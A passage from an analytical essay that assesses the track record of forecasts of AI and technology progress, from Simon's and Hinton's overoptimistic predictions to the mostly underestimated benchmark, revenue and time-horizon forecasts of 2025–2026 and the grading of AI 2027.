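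Albright attributes the better score for computing to trends already visible in 1967, when capabilities were rising steadily and costs were falling. This is some of the best evidence for extrapolation, because it covers predictions about what computers would do as well as prices. But it comes from one list, and from a field whose trends turned out to last exceptionally long.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of the nine forecast features they examined, the method and the time horizon, had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts were as likely to predict events too late as too early. This goes against the common belief that technology forecasts are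 far too optimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that belief as generally true but names computers and mobile phones as exceptions.

If the pattern found by Fye and colleagues holds for AI, METR's trend is more useful for estimating when AI might reach a milestone than for showing that it will.

### Predicting a quantity and predicting its effects

Wise found that Americans had predicted the effects of new technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. A quantity such as transistors per chip depends mainly on one industry that is trying to increase it. Its effects also depend on how customers, competitors and governments respond, which a trend line for the quantity doesn't show.

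The New Atlantis quotes Kurzweil's prediction that faster computers would bring continued economic expansion in 2009, with prices falling outside the computer industry too. Computers did become much faster, but 2009 was a year of deep recession. The recession began with mortgages and banks, so Kurzweil could not have foreseen it from the trend in computing power.

The AI forecasts include predictions about both quantities and effects. A work-year time horizon by 2028 is a quantity, and extrapolation has predicted quantities fairly well over a few years. The automation of AI research is partly an effect, because AI companies must also decide to rely on AI. But this research is the companies' own work, so fewer outside decisions could make the forecast wrong. Whether AI replaces engineers across the economy depends on millions of employers and customers, and the historical record gives much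 less reason to trust a predicted date for that.

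## How accurate have earlier forecasts of AI progress been?

The best-known AI forecasts from the 1950s to the 2010s were far too early about when machines would match people. Since 2022, most forecasters who gave numbers have underestimated progress. But the older forecasts were mainly about human work and the recent ones are mainly about test scores and revenue, so accuracy on one kind of forecast is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

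### Forecasts that expected too much

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The anonymous Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also lists his 1958 forecast with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39 years. Both forecasts were wrong about what machines would be able to do. The strongest chess programs of 1968 still played well below master level. Simon and Newell had written programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and they expected similar methods to work on everything else. Neither forecast was based on a measured trend.

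In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that exponential growth in computing power would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. He estimated the brain's capacity at about 10 trillion operations a second, and supercomputers had passed that figure by 2002. The trend continued, but computers still lacked humanlike abilities because nobody knew what program to run. Forecasts based on time horizons depend on a similar guess about how long a horizon AI needs to do research.

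In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than humans within five years, or perhaps ten. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate of the best systems at labelling images had fallen from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. Nobody had a comparable trend for a radiologist's work. Hinton was partly wrong about how reliable AI would be, but mostly wrong about how it would be adopted. AI did learn to read many kinds of scan, though systems that worked at one hospital often did worse at another. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton has admitted the mistake and that AI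 has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs.

Reliability was the main problem for driverless cars. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride service by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither forecast was extrapolated from a published measure of reliability. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, so the basic ability arrived roughly on time. But American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every death, so a month of perfect driving by one car is very little evidence that it is as safe as a human driver. Adoption took even longer, because Waymo had to test its cars in each new city and get permission to run them.

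### Forecasts that expected too little

Todd scored forecasts from the 18 months up to October 2026 by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events) and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

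Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
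| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more.

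The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

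An earlier tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, had a similar result. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the best scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The largest underestimate on a benchmark was on Cybench, which tests hacking, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the median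 for SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, was too high, at 88% compared with an actual score of 81%. The survey's respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI therefore depends largely on what happened in 2026.

### Why the forecasts for 2026 were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score can rise in the middle of its range when ability improves at a steady rate.

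FrontierMath illustrates the second mistake. The best score was 2% shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and about 40% a year later. Adding points at the same pace would have given almost 70% by September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. In the S-shaped formula behind the ECI, a steady gain in ability multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a constant factor. The odds rose more than 30-fold in that first year, and continued growth at that rate would have given a score of about 90% by September.

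That calculation benefits from hindsight about where to start. The best score jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced o3. If the calculation had started from 24% instead of 2%, it would have predicted only about 55%.

Revenue also stayed closer to its trend than to most people's expectations. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing about tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range. At that rate, $10 billion at the start of the year would have become a little under $50 billion by September. The actual figure was around $65 billion. But Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

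### A forecast that looked too low within seven weeks

Even people who extrapolate trends professionally have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's longest measured horizon was then about five hours, so the median required a little over two doublings. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so one of those doublings had apparently already happened.

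That estimate was too uncertain to be strong evidence by itself, but Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a C compiler and a web browser, and moved a large game to a new platform. Those jobs would take a person weeks or months, although they were unusually well specified. Cotra now thought it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

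The March forecast may turn out to be too high. In November, recent models could finish tasks of about 40 hours. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would reach about 52 hours on 31 December, roughly twice the January forecast and half the March one. METR changed its tasks in between, so nobody can score either forecast exactly. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to make such long tasks, and wondered whether the measure would still mean much, since teams usually split long projects into shorter tasks.

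Cotra and Todd made much the same mistake. Both assumed a growth rate between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. The recent trend would have given Cotra a forecast of about 37 hours.

Specific predictions of what AI would be unable to do have failed too. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions for the year. One was that AI without special training would not play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after several months of play, and in June Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

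### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated predictions, and its authors have graded them twice. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

*AI 2027* was more accurate on some subjects than others. It predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power mostly grew on schedule. The 80% time horizon advanced at 66% of the pace shown on the graph published with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. The horizon advanced at 104% of the pace that the underlying model actually implied.

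The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because seven of the 15 were about computing power, the authors averaged by category instead and got a lower score.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace in July, and a fuller update by Lifland and colleagues in August gave a range of 70–90%. The estimate may have risen partly because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

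By late 2026 the scenario was too cautious about revenue and far too optimistic about time horizons.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Speed-up of software research from AI, end of year | 1.9 times | 1.6–2.4 times |
| 80% time horizon, end of year | about 3 work weeks | 4–10 hours |

The speed-up in the last column is based on METR's assessment of Anthropic and on the assumption that algorithms contribute half of progress. The lower figure uses METR's result with other developers' models included. The higher figure uses METR's main result, which Lifland and colleagues described in November as five months ahead of the scenario. Few people expected a speed-up this large. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

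The time horizon in the last row is estimated from the 40-hour tasks that recent models can finish and the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons. The three work weeks in *AI 2027* are 12 to 30 times as long, which puts the horizon 13 to 18 months behind the scenario at METR's latest doubling time. It was on schedule at the start of the year, but it has fallen behind because the curve in *AI 2027* bends sharply upwards during 2026 and the real one has not. On the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, the 80% horizon is only about 15 minutes.

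Several other wrong predictions were about how people would respond to AI. The authors said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, although they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. In February they estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its nearest rival, instead of the predicted three to nine.

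### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal. The table shows its forecasters' median dates for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. It is based on the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
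|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the 2025 revisions as a long delay, but they had compared the new median with the authors' most likely year, 2027, instead of with the old median. Lifland's median did shift later by about four years between April 2025 and January 2026, partly because of corrections to the group's model and partly because METR found that AI had slowed developers down. In April 2026 both authors moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half, because METR's new tasks showed faster growth and new models kept up with that growth. By November the whole group thought it about as likely as not that such an AI would arrive before 2028.

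It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but if a median can move by four years in nine months, a median of 2027 shouldn't be read as a precise date. The group's full forecasts are much less precise than their medians suggest. Lifland and colleagues reported that in August 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030. Both men had the same data and model, so most of the difference came from their judgements about what the model left out and how to set its inputs.

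### The research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, one of the few targets for automating AI research that has come due. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) also reported that the company had met the goal by its own metrics, and OpenAI's post does not identify any outside evaluator.

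OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. In October, agents finished 35% of delegated 4–8-hour tasks without help. Extending the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's figures gives a success rate of about 17% on a task of three working days. That would be poor for an independent researcher, but the definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too.

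OpenAI's claim is reasonable under its own definition, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, which gave it a lot of leeway to declare success. It could also direct staff and computing power towards the target. The result is some evidence that OpenAI's roadmap is realistic, but weaker evidence that it will meet its March 2028 goal, which requires much more independent work.

### Which forecasts have come due

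Since 2022, extrapolating trends has usually predicted benchmark scores and revenue more accurately than expert intuition has. There is far less evidence about forecasts that AI will replace workers, and most of it is unfavourable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by early September, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

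This looks much worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, but Todd asked how late a prediction was, while the ledger counts any missed deadline as a failure. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic reported that share for its own code in September 2026, 18 months later. For Anthropic, that is at the edge of Todd's range. The prediction still missed for programming in general, and Amodei hadn't limited it to his own company.

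The most ambitious forecasts aren't due yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in effective compute to predict human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. The outcome will be one of the first real tests of forecasts that AI can take over expert work.

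The choice of questions affects all these scores. A forecasting panel needs questions that somebody can settle by a fixed date, which favours benchmarks and revenue over the quality of research ideas or the number of jobs lost. The errors also aren't independent. One unusually fast year raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tests together, so three forecasts that were too low may be little more than one mistake. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has the opposite bias, because it lists predictions only while they are open or after they have failed.

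Forecasts on a broader set of questions have a more ordinary record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% graded fully right is close to the score of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, though the two sets of predictions may differ in difficulty.

Forecasters also select themselves, since researchers who think an intelligence explosion is a silly idea have less reason to publish a forecast or give up an hour to discuss it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 agreed. They found some by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations and professional contacts. Twenty of the 25 considered the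 automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies.

Access to unreleased models probably helped AI company leaders do well in Todd's scoring. But these leaders also benefit when investors and recruits expect fast progress. Progress sped up during the 18 months Todd covered, which favoured habitual optimists. If it had slowed, the same optimism would have made the leaders one of the least accurate groups.
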